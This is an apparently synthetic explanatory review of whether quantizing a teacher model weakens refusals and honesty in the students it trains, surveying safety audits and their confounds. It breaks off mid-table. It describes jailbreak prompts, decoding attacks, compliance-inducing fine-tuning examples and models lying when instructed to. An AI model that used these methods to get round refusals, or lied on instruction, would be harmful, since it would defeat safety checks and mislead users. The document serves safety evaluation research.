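# Does quantizing a teacher model weaken the safety behavior of its students?

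## Quantization, teachers and students

A large language model is a program whose behavior depends on billions of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Quantization means rounding those weights to fit in fewer bits, commonly 4 instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers often combine the two by quantizing a large model and using it to write or grade the text that other models learn from. Some of that text, such as refusals of dangerous requests, is meant to make the student safe. If quantization has weakened the teacher's safety behavior, the student's may be weaker too.

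### Rounding the weights

Developers usually release a model with 16-bit weights, in bf16 or FP16 format, which is called "full precision" here. Four bits can encode only sixteen values, so quantization software splits the weights into small groups, chooses a step size for each group, and replaces every weight with a whole number of steps.

Suppose a group of four weights is 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and −0.70. The largest absolute value is 0.70, and dividing it by 7 gives a step of 0.1. Rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of the step gives 0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.7. The file stores only the step and the whole numbers 3, −1, 1 and −7. The rounding errors (new weight minus old) are −0.01, +0.02, +0.03 and 0.

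*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives the general formula as Q(w) = Δ · Round(w/Δ), where the step Δ is the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 2^(N−1) and N is the number of bits. (At four bits this divisor is 8, while the example here uses 7; formats differ.) The average error is about a quarter of a step, so one large weight increases the error across its whole group. If the last weight in the example had been −1.40, the step would have been 0.2 and the 0.07 would have been rounded to zero. This is why formats keep groups small, typically 32 to 128 weights. Each extra bit also cuts the variance of the error to about a quarter of its previous value, by the standard approximation used in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026).

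The rounding errors are the same for every prompt given to a build, which is one quantized copy of a model made with a particular method, bit width and software.

Methods differ in how they pick the rounded values. Round-to-nearest does only what the example shows. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) first runs sample text through the model, then rounds each layer's weights one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the weights not yet rounded to keep the layer's output on the sample text close to the original. Once 0.31 has been rounded to 0.3, GPTQ can shift the other three weights a little to make up for the missing 0.01.

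AWQ uses sample text differently, to measure the size of the inputs that the weights multiply. Lin and colleagues found that these sizes identify the 0.1 to 1 percent of weights that matter far more than the rest. AWQ scales those weights up before rounding and scales their inputs down by the same factor, which keeps the product the same but reduces the effect of rounding error. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model at 3 bits, doubling the most important 1 percent of weights lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 23.54 to 11.92, compared with 10.86 at full precision. GPTQ and AWQ are both designed to preserve layer outputs on whatever sample text the developer supplies, and neither has a term for refusal in its objective.

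GGUF is a file format used by llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, and it has its own rounding schemes. The older schemes give each block of 32 weights one scale. The newer "K-quants" group weights into super-blocks of 256 with finer scales inside them. Q4_K_M, a common choice, uses about 4.5 bits per weight by Kurt's estimate, while the builds in Kaya (2026), *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used 5.00. A nominally 4-bit file keeps some parts of the model at higher precision.

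MXFP4 departs furthest from the worked example, because its values are unevenly spaced. Each weight is one of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign, times a scale that 32 weights share, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *BATQuant*. The scale has to be a power of two, which spares the hardware a multiplication, according to *Cruella* (2026), a paper on chip design. For a block whose largest weight is −0.70 the scale comes out at 0.125, with these results:

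| Original weight | Even steps of 0.1 | Error | MXFP4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.3 | −0.01 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| −0.12 | −0.1 | +0.02 | −0.125 | −0.005 |
| 0.07 | 0.1 | +0.03 | 0.0625 | −0.0075 |
| −0.70 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.05 |

Both columns show 4-bit copies of the same weights, but their errors differ in size, and some also differ in sign. A developer therefore cannot tell which errors a model has just from knowing that it is 4-bit.

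The results above concern rounding after training, but a developer can instead build rounding into training so that the model adapts to it. The Chinese lab DeepSeek does this in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its training software keeps a high-precision master copy of the weights, computes with a rounded version at each step, and applies the corrections to the master copy. OpenAI also did the later training of its open models, the stage that teaches refusals, with most of the weights already in MXFP4, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Results from models rounded after training may not apply to models that learned to refuse with rounded weights. Low-precision training can come very close to ordinary training in overall accuracy. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter model reached a validation loss (its average prediction error on unseen text)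 of 3.3350, against 3.3283 for the same training in bf16. That figure is an average over ordinary text, so it doesn't directly measure safety.

### How a teacher trains a student

In the simplest kind of distillation, the developer sends the teacher a set of prompts, collects its sampled replies, and trains the student to reproduce them as if they were correct. This requires only text from the teacher. In the pipeline of *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), the teacher answers each dataset once and students of several sizes train on the same answers, so any fault in those answers reaches every student.

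The teacher's full token probabilities give the student more information than the teacher's text alone. A token is a word or part of a word, and at each position a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The student learns to match all of these probabilities instead of copying the one token the teacher wrote. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum over all tokens a of q(a) · log(q(a)/π(a)), where q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and π(a) is the student's. It is zero only when the teacher and student assign the same probabilities.

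In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it token by token. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes the purpose as guiding the student on the text it actually produces, including after its own mistakes, which a fixed set of teacher answers would never cover. The version that needs the least compute scores only the token the student chose, using the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. Suppose the student opens a reply to a dangerous request with "Sure", at probability 0.5, and the teacher gives that word 0.1. The score is log 0.2, or about −1.6, so training makes the word less likely. Other versions compare the top few tokens or the entire vocabulary. DeepSeek compared the entire vocabulary when it merged more than ten specialist teachers into one student, because scores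 from single tokens made training unstable.

Finally, a teacher can supply preference labels. It picks the better of two replies to the same prompt, and the developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which then scores the student's replies during further training. Labels from a model are appealing because they are cheaper than human ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts a human label at a dollar or more and a label from a strong model at less than a cent. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the earliest documented large-scale case, a model revises its own answers to fit written principles and also uses those principles to choose between pairs of answers. Model-written replies, refusals and preference labels used to train safe behavior are called synthetic alignment data.

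### Why developers quantize the teacher

Good teachers tend to be large. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 175 billion weights takes up 350 GB, more than the 192 GB of memory on Nvidia's B200, a leading data-center chip. At 4.25 bits per weight, it would take up about 93 GB and fit on one chip. It would also generate text faster, because the speed of generating one token at a time depends mainly on how quickly the chip can read the weights from memory. Frantar and colleagues measured a speedup of about 3.25 times on an older Nvidia chip, the A100.

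On-policy distillation gives developers another reason to quantize the teacher, because teacher and student must run together. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a machine with eight GPUs, four for the student and four for the teacher. Since the teacher isn't being trained, its share of the memory is the part a developer would most like to cut. But Verma also notes that rounding the teacher's weights shifts its probabilities, which are the entire training signal.

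Some developers may use a quantized teacher without deliberately choosing to. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, calls quantization part of the default path for running models locally or on a small budget, so anyone who generates training data on such a setup is probably using a quantized teacher already.

### Refusal, honesty and instruction-following

Of the three kinds of behavior relevant here, refusal is the easiest to count. Testers send a model a set of harmful requests and record the share it fulfils, called the attack success rate. A model could score perfectly by refusing everything, so testers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests it turns down. XSTest, a common test for over-refusal, contains 250 safe prompts.

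Simple tests identify refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I can't help". Others have a second model read the request and the reply and decide whether the reply is a refusal. The two methods can disagree so much that Kadadekar flags any build where their refusal rates differ by 20 points or more. Judge models also make mistakes. In Kaya's study, the judge model and a human labeler agreed on 78 to 90 percent of replies, depending on the model under test.

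Most quantization studies measure honesty with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. It tests whether a model's answers are true, which is only part of honesty, since a model can answer these questions truthfully and still mislead a user about its own actions. Instruction-following studies use IFEval, which gives instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format. Its scores are easier to trust because they don't need a judge.

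To compare a quantized build with its original, testers give both the same prompts. The paired shift is the change in a rate, in percentage points. Kaya distinguishes it from churn, the share of prompts whose label changes. Suppose that on 100 harmful prompts, the quantized build newly complies with six and newly refuses four. Churn is 10 percent, but the attack success rate rises by only 2 points. Large churn with no shift means that individual answers are unstable, not that the model has become less safe.

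### How a small change reverses a reply

Whether a model refuses depends largely on the first few tokens of its reply, because each later token has to continue what is already there. Suppose a full-precision model, faced with a borderline request, gives "I" (as in "I can't help with that") a probability of 0.52 and "Sure" a probability of 0.48. Rounding slightly shifts the underlying scores, and the quantized copy gives "I" 0.49 and "Sure" 0.51. If the software always takes the most probable token, the reply now begins with "Sure" and probably goes on to comply, even though the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities is only about 0.002.

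The same shift in the underlying scores hardly matters when one token is already very likely. If the original model had given "I" a probability of 0.98, the shift would have lowered it only to about 0.977. Rounding therefore mainly threatens refusals that were close calls, and it can just as easily turn a close call from compliance to refusal.

The effect on the student depends on the kind of distillation. If the student learns from sampled replies, it would get an entire compliant answer where the full-precision teacher would have refused. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities would see a much smaller change, from 0.52 to 0.49.

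### Two links and four routes

Quantizing a teacher can weaken its students' safety behavior only if it changes the teacher's behavior and the change reaches the students. Audits show that quantization does change the behavior of some builds, although the direction varies. Kadadekar found builds that refuse far less than their originals, and Kaya found one that complies less. Evidence on whether such changes reach students comes mostly from teachers that researchers altered by other means. No published experiment appears to compare the safety of matched students trained on the full-precision and quantized copies of the same teacher, so any claim about how quantizing a teacher affects its students' safety is for now an inference.

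The natural measure for such an experiment would be a transfer ratio, the student's change in attack success rate divided by the teacher's. If quantization raised the teacher's rate by 8 points, and a student of the quantized copy had a rate 2 points higher than a student of the original, the ratio would be 0.25.

A change in the teacher could reach the student by several routes. The most obvious is visible content, where the teacher writes something harmful or false and the student learns to write it too. Developers already look for such content. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia found nationalistic phrases in some teachers' answers and used keyword filters to remove them.

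Filtering can also weaken a student's safety behavior by leaving refusals out of its training data. If a quantized teacher complies with a request it should have declined, and a filter then deletes the harmful reply, the training set contains nothing objectionable but also no example of declining that request.

Wrong labels matter when the teacher grades replies instead of writing them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference data from models as low in noise but strongly biased, so its errors tend to point the same way. A build's rounding error is fixed, so if it made the teacher slightly favor compliant replies, it would do so across the whole dataset, and more labels would not average the mistake away. On-policy scores have the same weakness for individual tokens. If rounding raised the teacher's probability for "Sure" from 0.1 to 0.15 in the earlier example, the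 score would weaken from −1.6 to −1.2, and training would discourage the word less.

The last route is through hidden patterns in harmless text. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait of its teacher from data that show no visible sign of it, such as lists of numbers. Researchers have produced this effect with teachers they altered on purpose. If rounding error in a quantized teacher can affect students the same way, deleting every bad reply from the training set would not be enough to prevent it.

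## Refusal in quantized models

A quantized teacher can pass on weaker refusals only if quantization has weakened them, and audits of quantized models have produced conflicting results on this from the start. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of GPTQ and AWQ. According to *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026), the earlier study found that compression can make a model refuse either less or more, and that moderate 4-bit rounding sometimes preserves or even improves trustworthiness.

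Two audits from June 2026 disagree just as widely. Kadadekar found 4-bit builds that refused up to 68 points less often than the originals used for comparison. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found that 4-bit rounding left the attack success rate unchanged or lowered it in seven of nine models. Some of the gap arises because the audits tested different builds. But Kadadekar's largest figures also depend on a counting method that misses many refusals, and on a change of software that accompanied the change of weights.

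### Good text, fewer refusals

Developers often check a compressed model's text quality first, and cut back on safety tests if the text looks fine. Kadadekar tested whether that shortcut is safe, using six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The audit covers 51 combinations of model and format, made up of 40 GGUF files, from 16 bits per weight down to under 3 (Q2_K), and five AWQ and six GPTQ builds at 4 bits. Each combination answered 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. The safety prompts included 100 direct requests for harmful help from AdvBench, a widely used test set, and 120 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get around refusals.

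The main quality measure was BERTScore, which estimates how close a reply's meaning is to that of a reference answer. Kadadekar calls a build a hidden danger if its quality stayed within 2 points of the original's, or improved, while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine builds met this definition. Seven were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds tested, and their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points. The other two were GGUF builds at roughly 3 and 2 bits. In the most extreme case, the refusal rate of a GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B fell by 68 points while its BERTScore rose by 8, so a developer who checked only quality would have thought it better than the original.

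Refusal rates also fell in the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B, by 25 and 48 points respectively. Their text quality dropped by about 13 points, so an ordinary quality check would have flagged both builds.

Quality scores cannot replace safety tests, because the two do not move together in every model. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of a quality measure and a safety measure, and in every pair the two rose and fell together in some models but moved in opposite directions in others. BERTScore and refusal, for example, moved together in three models and in opposite directions in the other three. Since a refusal can depend on a single early token, rounding can reverse many refusals without lowering a quality score that averages over whole replies.

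In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They rounded each model's cache, the intermediate results it stores as it reads and writes, rather than the weights. Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent. This doesn't show what rounding the weights does, but it is independent evidence that a model can keep predicting text well while refusing less.

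### Keyword counts and judge scores

Kadadekar's range of 12 to 68 points comes from software that searches replies for stock refusal phrases. A longer write-up from the same research program, Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), also gives the changes as scored by a judge model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. The two methods give very different results for some builds. The table shows changes from the original in points.

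| Build | Text quality (BERTScore) | Refusals by keyword | Refusals by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q4_K_M | +1.9 | −3.2 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q2_K | −9.6 | −56.8 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Q4_K_M | −0.9 | −10.0 | 0.0 |
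| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |

By keyword count, the Q2_K build of Llama-3.2-1B lost more than half its refusals, but by the judge's labels it still refused about 98 percent of the time. The build had mostly changed the wording of its refusals. A change in wording probably also explains part of the drop in the AWQ and GPTQ builds of the same model, whose most common refusal opening changed from "I can't assist with" to other phrases. The judge's labels still show large losses in those two builds, and for the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B they nearly match the keyword counts.

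Q4_K_M looks much safer by the judge's count than by keyword matching. No Q4_K_M build changed the judged refusal rate by more than 2.73 points. The 10-point drop that keyword matching showed for Llama-3.2-3B disappears, because the judge counted every reply as a refusal both before and after quantization.

Mistral-7B's results are the hardest to interpret. Its AWQ and GPTQ builds are on the list of hidden dangers because their refusal rates, measured by keyword matching, fell by 16 and 12 points. But Mistral often refuses with phrases that the keywords miss, such as "I must clarify that I". Keyword matching detected refusals in only 24 percent of the baseline's replies, while the judge found them in 91 percent. Because keyword matching misses about three-quarters of the baseline's refusals, the drops are weak evidence that the quantized builds comply more.

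Kadadekar also had a second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. It agreed with Gemma on 89.9 percent of them, and the relabeling removed no build from the hidden-danger list. This makes an error peculiar to Gemma less likely, but both judges are language models and may share mistakes that a human would catch.

### Different software for the original and the copy

According to Banterhearts, the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Transformers, a Python library from Hugging Face, while the original models used as baselines ran in Ollama, a program based on llama.cpp. The GGUF builds also ran in Ollama, so this difference in software doesn't affect their results. For the two 7-billion-parameter models, the baseline was an 8-bit file, Q8_0, because no 16-bit version was available in Ollama.

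A change of software can have a large effect on its own. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026) compared 4-bit and 8-bit copies of Llama-3.2-1B in Ollama with the full-precision model in two other programs, vLLM and TGI. The quantized copies refused 88 to 95 percent of AdvBench requests, while the full-precision model refused only 54 percent. On jailbreak prompts the gap was wider, at 92 to 98 percent against 50 percent. Quantization cannot explain the gap, because the full-precision model refused far less often. The 4-bit and 8-bit copies in Ollama scored almost the same, and vLLM and TGI led to the same verdict on 95.7 percent of prompts. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests varied by only 4 points across all the setups.

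The likely cause is the chat template, the set of markers that tells a model where the system instructions and the user's message begin and end. A model learns to refuse in conversations laid out with particular markers, and a different layout can fall outside what it learned. GGUF files carry their own template, while vLLM and TGI use settings from the Hugging Face version of the model. Banterhearts found that replies from the two groups of programs shared only 20 to 28 percent of their tokens, which fits this explanation. But the researchers did not test the same weights with different templates, and they describe the explanation as supported but not proven.

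This makes the largest figures in Kadadekar's audit hard to attribute to rounding. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-1B lost 62 and 68 points by keyword matching, but the same model lost 34 to 48 points from a change of inference program alone. Subtracting one drop from the other would not reliably isolate the effect of rounding, because Transformers is a different program from vLLM and TGI and may apply the chat template differently. The 8-point rise in quality also suggests that more than the weights changed, since there is little reason to expect rounding to improve a model's text that much.

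Llama-3.2-3B provides stronger evidence of a real loss. Its AWQ and GPTQ builds lost 21 to 23 points by both scoring methods, while its overall safety score differed by only about 6 points between programs. That score includes questions about bias and truthfulness, which the change of program hardly affected, so the difference in refusals could be about twice as large, but that would still not account for the whole loss.

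In a small follow-up test for a model card, *Quantization Details*, Kadadekar (2026) ran an AWQ build of Qwen2.5-1.5B and its full-precision original in the same version of Transformers. The original had correctly refused 12 of the test's 40 prompts, and the AWQ build refused all 12 as well. In the larger audit, this model's AWQ build had a refusal rate 25 points lower than the original's, as measured by keyword matching. The follow-up is too small to overturn that result, because with only 12 prompts the true loss could still be as high as 24 percent. It also found a slight change in the opposite direction, with the AWQ build refusing one of ten harmless or borderline requests that the original had answered, a request about picking locks. The judge had flagged a second reply as a refusal, but Kadadekar read it and found an ordinary explanation of how a rainbow forms.

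### Audits that found smaller changes

Prasad and Pal collected about 322,000 replies, compared with Kadadekar's 49,000. They tested nine instruction-tuned models from six families at three precisions (full precision, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ) and six sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the software always takes the most probable one. There were 161 configurations in all, with about 2,000 replies for each. A panel of six models judged the replies.

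SmolLM3-3B was the clear exception to the reassuring overall result. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent at 4 bits, and it already had the weakest safety behavior of the nine models before quantization. A developer who relied on the average across all nine could easily miss that one quantized model had become nearly twice as likely to comply with harmful requests.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also reports small changes on the English prompts in MultiJail, a test of harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of unsafe replies rose from 16.0 percent to 17.5 with AWQ and 19.2 with GPTQ. In Gemma-7B, it fell from 6.9 percent to 6.2 with AWQ and 6.1 with GPTQ. The standard deviations were about 3 points for the Llama model and up to 1.6 for the Gemma model, so chance could account for most of these differences.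 Still, the results make a loss as large as Kadadekar's worst cases very unlikely for these particular quantized models.

Kaya summarizes another audit, which covered 66 quantized variants and checked its judge model against human labels. No quantization method was consistently the safest. This is evidence against a simple ranking, such as one where AWQ is always worse than some other 4-bit method.

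### Sampling settings

The same model and quantization method can look safe in one audit and unsafe in another. AWQ slightly lowered Gemma-7B's share of unsafe replies on MultiJail, but *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a 4-bit AWQ build of Gemma-7B complied with harmful requests 17.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.4 percent for the original. The two audits used different prompts and possibly different builds. *Q-resafe* also used a decoding attack, which changes the sampling settings to make harmful replies more likely.

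The Llama-2-7B results show why quantized and full-precision models need to be tested with the same sampling settings. The full-precision model's attack success rate was 0.3 percent in the ordinary test and 29.8 percent under the decoding attack, which changes the sampling settings. The 4-bit AWQ build's rate under the same attack was 42.4 percent. Changing the sampling settings was therefore associated with a rise of 29.5 points, and quantization with a further 12.6 points. Comparing the 4-bit build under attack with the full-precision model in the ordinary test would wrongly attribute the whole increase to quantization.

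Even the 12.6-point rise may not be entirely due to rounding. An 8-bit build reached 39.1 percent, a rise of 9.3 points. Eight-bit steps are about one-sixteenth the size of 4-bit steps, so if rounding error were the main cause, the 8-bit rise should be much smaller. Random variation or a difference in the test setup may have contributed to both figures.

Sampling makes individual refusals unreliable even when the weights stay the same. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports repeated replies from four models to 876 harmful prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the decision to refuse or comply flipped on 5.1 percent of prompts at temperature 0 and 23.6 percent at temperature 1. An audit that compares one sampled reply from the original model with one from the quantized build will therefore find many changed answers that quantization did not cause. In the more vulnerable models that Prasad and Pal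 tested, decisions also became much less stable at high temperatures, although the average attack success rate changed only modestly. They found no general tendency for quantized models to be especially unsafe at high temperatures.

Random flips matter less for a teacher's training data than a steady shift, because they roughly cancel out over many prompts.

### Harmful text used during quantization

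Some quantization methods train the model on example conversations as they compress it. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when those examples are harmful. They used three such methods:

- AQLM compresses a trained model and then fine-tunes it to recover lost quality.
- LLM-QAT trains all the weights with rounding switched on.
- QLoRA keeps the rounded weights fixed and trains a small set of extra weights on top.

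Each method received ten examples from one of three sources. The first was ordinary chat, the second paired requests that were not themselves toxic with replies designed to make the model more compliant, and the third paired harmful requests with harmful answers. The table gives the resulting attack success rates for Llama-2-7B, in percent, for the first and third sources.

| Method | Ordinary chat, 4-bit | Ordinary chat, 8-bit | Harmful answers, 4-bit | Harmful answers, 8-bit |
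|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5 | 17.1 | 77.4 | 75.3 |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9 | 15.1 | 71.2 | 65.4 |
| QLoRA | 42.3 | 41.7 | 85.3 | 83.2 |

The compliance examples weakened refusals about as much as the openly harmful ones, with rates of 75.5 to 83.4 percent at 4 bits. A developer who filters out toxic requests could therefore still let through examples that undo a model's refusals.

Fine-tuning is a more likely cause of the loss of safety in these figures than quantization, which Chen and colleagues blame. Switching from ordinary chat to either of the other two sources raised the Llama model's rate by at least 35 points, while switching between 4 and 8 bits always changed it by less than 7 points. The original model's 0.3 percent is a poor baseline because that model had no extra fine-tuning. A fair test of rounding would compare the quantized models with a full-precision model fine-tuned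 on the same ten examples. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which light fine-tuning weakened the safety of full-precision models.

The results also don't show that harmful sample text would ruin an ordinary AWQ or GPTQ build, because those methods use the text only to choose the rounded values and don't train the model to imitate it. The sample text tends to be bland. For example, Kadadekar's AWQ build of Qwen2.5-1.5B used 128 samples from Wikipedia articles. Such text gives the method no information about which weights matter most for refusing a dangerous request. That is a plausible reason for some losses, but testing it would require builds that differ only in their sample text.

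### Model size and build

Quantization seems to weaken refusal more in small models. *MOMAT* (2026), a paper on defending quantized models against jailbreaks, compares two models before and after quantization. The attack success rate against the model with 7 billion weights rose by 4.4 points on AdvBench and 3.0 on a second test, while the rate against the model with 13 billion fell by 0.7 and 2.0. The paper attributes this to the larger model's spare capacity to absorb rounding errors. Two models are too few to establish a link with size, but other results also suggest one. Park and colleagues (2026), whose study Kaya summarizes, tested GGUF builds by inserting the opening of a compliant reply into the model's own turn for it to continue. The failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models.

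Size may matter partly because small models often have weaker refusals before quantization. SmolLM3-3B had the weakest safety behavior of Prasad and Pal's nine models and showed the clearest damage. If this is because more of its refusals were only slightly more likely than compliance, a large model with similarly narrow margins might be just as vulnerable.

Developers have most reason to quantize teachers far bigger than the models in these audits. Kadadekar's largest models have about 7 billion weights, and the larger model in *MOMAT* has 13 billion. If size does protect refusals, the audits overstate the danger for these larger teachers. Xu and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion weights and found no bit width that was safe for all of them, but they rounded the cache rather than the weights.

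The effect on refusal also depends on the particular build. Kaya found that 4-bit quantization shifted refusal in opposite directions in two models of similar size, while a Q4_K_M build shifted it in neither. The format name does not determine the rounding errors either. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes attempts to recreate published GGUF files from their originals. The researchers reproduced the 16-bit version exactly, but not the quantized weights. One obstacle was that they could not recompute the importance matrix, a set of measurements from sample text that guides the rounding. They recommend that GGUF files record the version and build settings of the software that made them. Without that information, two developers who both use Q4_K_M may have different weights, and an audit of one file may not hold for the other.

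### Finding a change and explaining it

An audit can show that a particular quantized build refuses less often than its original on a particular set of prompts. Even that requires the same software, chat template, sampling settings and judge for both models, which Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ comparisons lacked. Testers also need to know how many verdicts would change anyway. Kaya used 8-bit builds to measure this, and the judge's label changed on 3 to 10 percent of prompts even though the overall rates barely moved. The judge can also distort the rates. For one of Kaya's models, the judge labeled 21 percent of replies harmful, while humans labeled 38 percent harmful.

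A quantized model might refuse less often because it no longer recognizes that a request is dangerous, or because it recognizes the danger and complies anyway. Prosvirnin and colleagues point out that these failures look the same in the text of a reply, so they examine the model's internal state after it has read the prompt but before it has written anything. They check whether words related to danger and refusal are more prominent for harmful prompts than for harmless ones that sound alarming.

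Kadadekar also looked inside the models for an explanation, using 17 full-precision, AWQ and GPTQ versions. One test examined the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activity that helps determine whether it refuses. The direction was almost unchanged in every quantized build, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.97, where 1 means identical. It therefore did not distinguish the builds with hidden dangers from the others, and neither did measures of how certain the model was about its next token.

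A fourth test did find that neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. This suggests a way that rounding could affect refusals in particular. However, the extra error appeared both in builds that kept their refusals and in builds that lost them, so it cannot explain which builds become less safe.

Comparing a quantized model only with its original doesn't show whether any effect on refusal depends on the particular rounding errors or would result from any change to the weights of the same size. To find out, researchers have to change the original weights by the same amount in other patterns and repeat the test.

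## Honesty and instruction-following in quantized models

A teacher that refuses every dangerous request can still write false answers or ignore the rules its developer gave it. Researchers have tested quantized models for both problems mainly with general accuracy benchmarks, so the evidence is more limited than it is for refusal. On those benchmarks, most 4-bit versions score within a few points of their originals. At least one quantized model, though, followed instructions far worse than its original while doing just as well at mathematics.

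A quantized model can give a false answer for several reasons. Rounding may have damaged the information the model needs to tell true from false. The model may still have that information but answer incorrectly. Or the prompt may have pushed the model toward a falsehood, as a leading question does. Most benchmarks do not distinguish between these causes.

### True and false statements

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, come closest to separating honesty from instruction-following. They gave models with 7 to 72 billion weights simple statements about topics such as the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words, and asked whether each was "True" or "False". Other versions negated the statements or joined two of them with "and" or "or". They also tested common knowledge with another 4,450 vaguer claims.

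Every 4-bit build scored within 3 points of its original on the plain and negated statements. The worst 4-bit result came from an AWQ build of Qwen2.5-14B, whose accuracy fell from 91.8 to 73.7 percent on statements joined by "and" and by 8 points on the common-knowledge claims. The GPTQ build of the same model lost nothing on either test, so the problem was specific to the AWQ build rather than to 4-bit rounding in general.

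At 2 bits, the results depended even more on the build. One 2-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B judged 92.0 percent of negated statements correctly, close to the original's 93.2 percent, while another judged only 49.4 percent correctly, about chance. (The paper's text names the wrong copy as the damaged one, but its table shows the correct one.) Larger models lost less accuracy. A 2-bit copy of Llama-3.1-70B stayed within 3 points of its original on both plain and negated statements.

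Fu and colleagues tested whether the models still encoded the truth of a statement by training a simple classifier on each model's internal activity just before it answered. They tested the classifier on a topic absent from its training data. In the upper layers, it separated true from false statements almost perfectly, both in the full-precision Llama-3.1-8B and in its AWQ version. However, true and false statements were farther apart in the original model's activity than in that of the quantized copies. Four-bit rounding therefore seems to blur this information slightly without destroying it.

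*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that a linear classifier can tell truthful from invented answers using the middle layers of three 4-bit chat models. This shows that the information is present in the quantized models, but because all three were 4-bit, it doesn't show how much of that information rounding removed.

### Prompts that ask for a lie

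Fu and colleagues also tested 18 wordings of an instruction, placed before each statement, that told the model to be honest, to judge neutrally or to lie. The honest and neutral instructions gave stable, accurate answers, while the deceptive ones often turned correct answers into false ones. The classifier could still tell from the model's internal activity whether a statement was true.

The paper's results don't support describing this as a weakness of quantized models, as its abstract does. The deceptive instructions had the same effect on full-precision models, and Fu and colleagues leave the question of whether quantization makes models more susceptible to future work. The test also doesn't separate honesty from obedience. A model that lies when told to lie is following its instructions, so a model that lied less often might just be worse at following them.

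A more relevant test for a teacher would use prompts that suggest a falsehood without instructing the model to state it, such as "Some people believe this. What do you think?" Fu and colleagues list such prompts as future work. The closest existing evidence comes from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions.

### TruthfulQA

Most studies use the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which measures how much probability a model gives to the true answers on a fixed list. *Exploring the Trade-Offs* (Lee, Park and colleagues) tested quantized Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights. No 4-bit build lost more than 3.6 points, and most lost less than 2. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024) tuned its quantization settings more carefully, and its 4-bit models lost at most 1.7 points. In Kurt's comparison of GGUF formats for Llama-3.1-8B, Q4_K_M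 lost 0.3 points and the older Q4_0 lost 2.1.

These losses are small, but they can be larger than the same model's average loss across tests. Kurtić and colleagues' 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B kept 96.9 percent of the original model's TruthfulQA score and 98.7 percent of its average score across seven tests.

TruthfulQA also misses severe damage. In Lee and colleagues' study, a 4-bit GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B lost 25 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but only 1.9 on TruthfulQA. This may be partly because a model that spread its probability evenly over the listed answers would still get a moderate score, which limits how far a weak model's score can fall. A stable TruthfulQA score is therefore poor evidence that a quantized model is still honest.

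The open-ended version is more relevant because teachers usually write their own answers. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with its multiple-choice score for comparison.

| Build | Truthful answers (%) | Informative answers (%) | Multiple-choice score |
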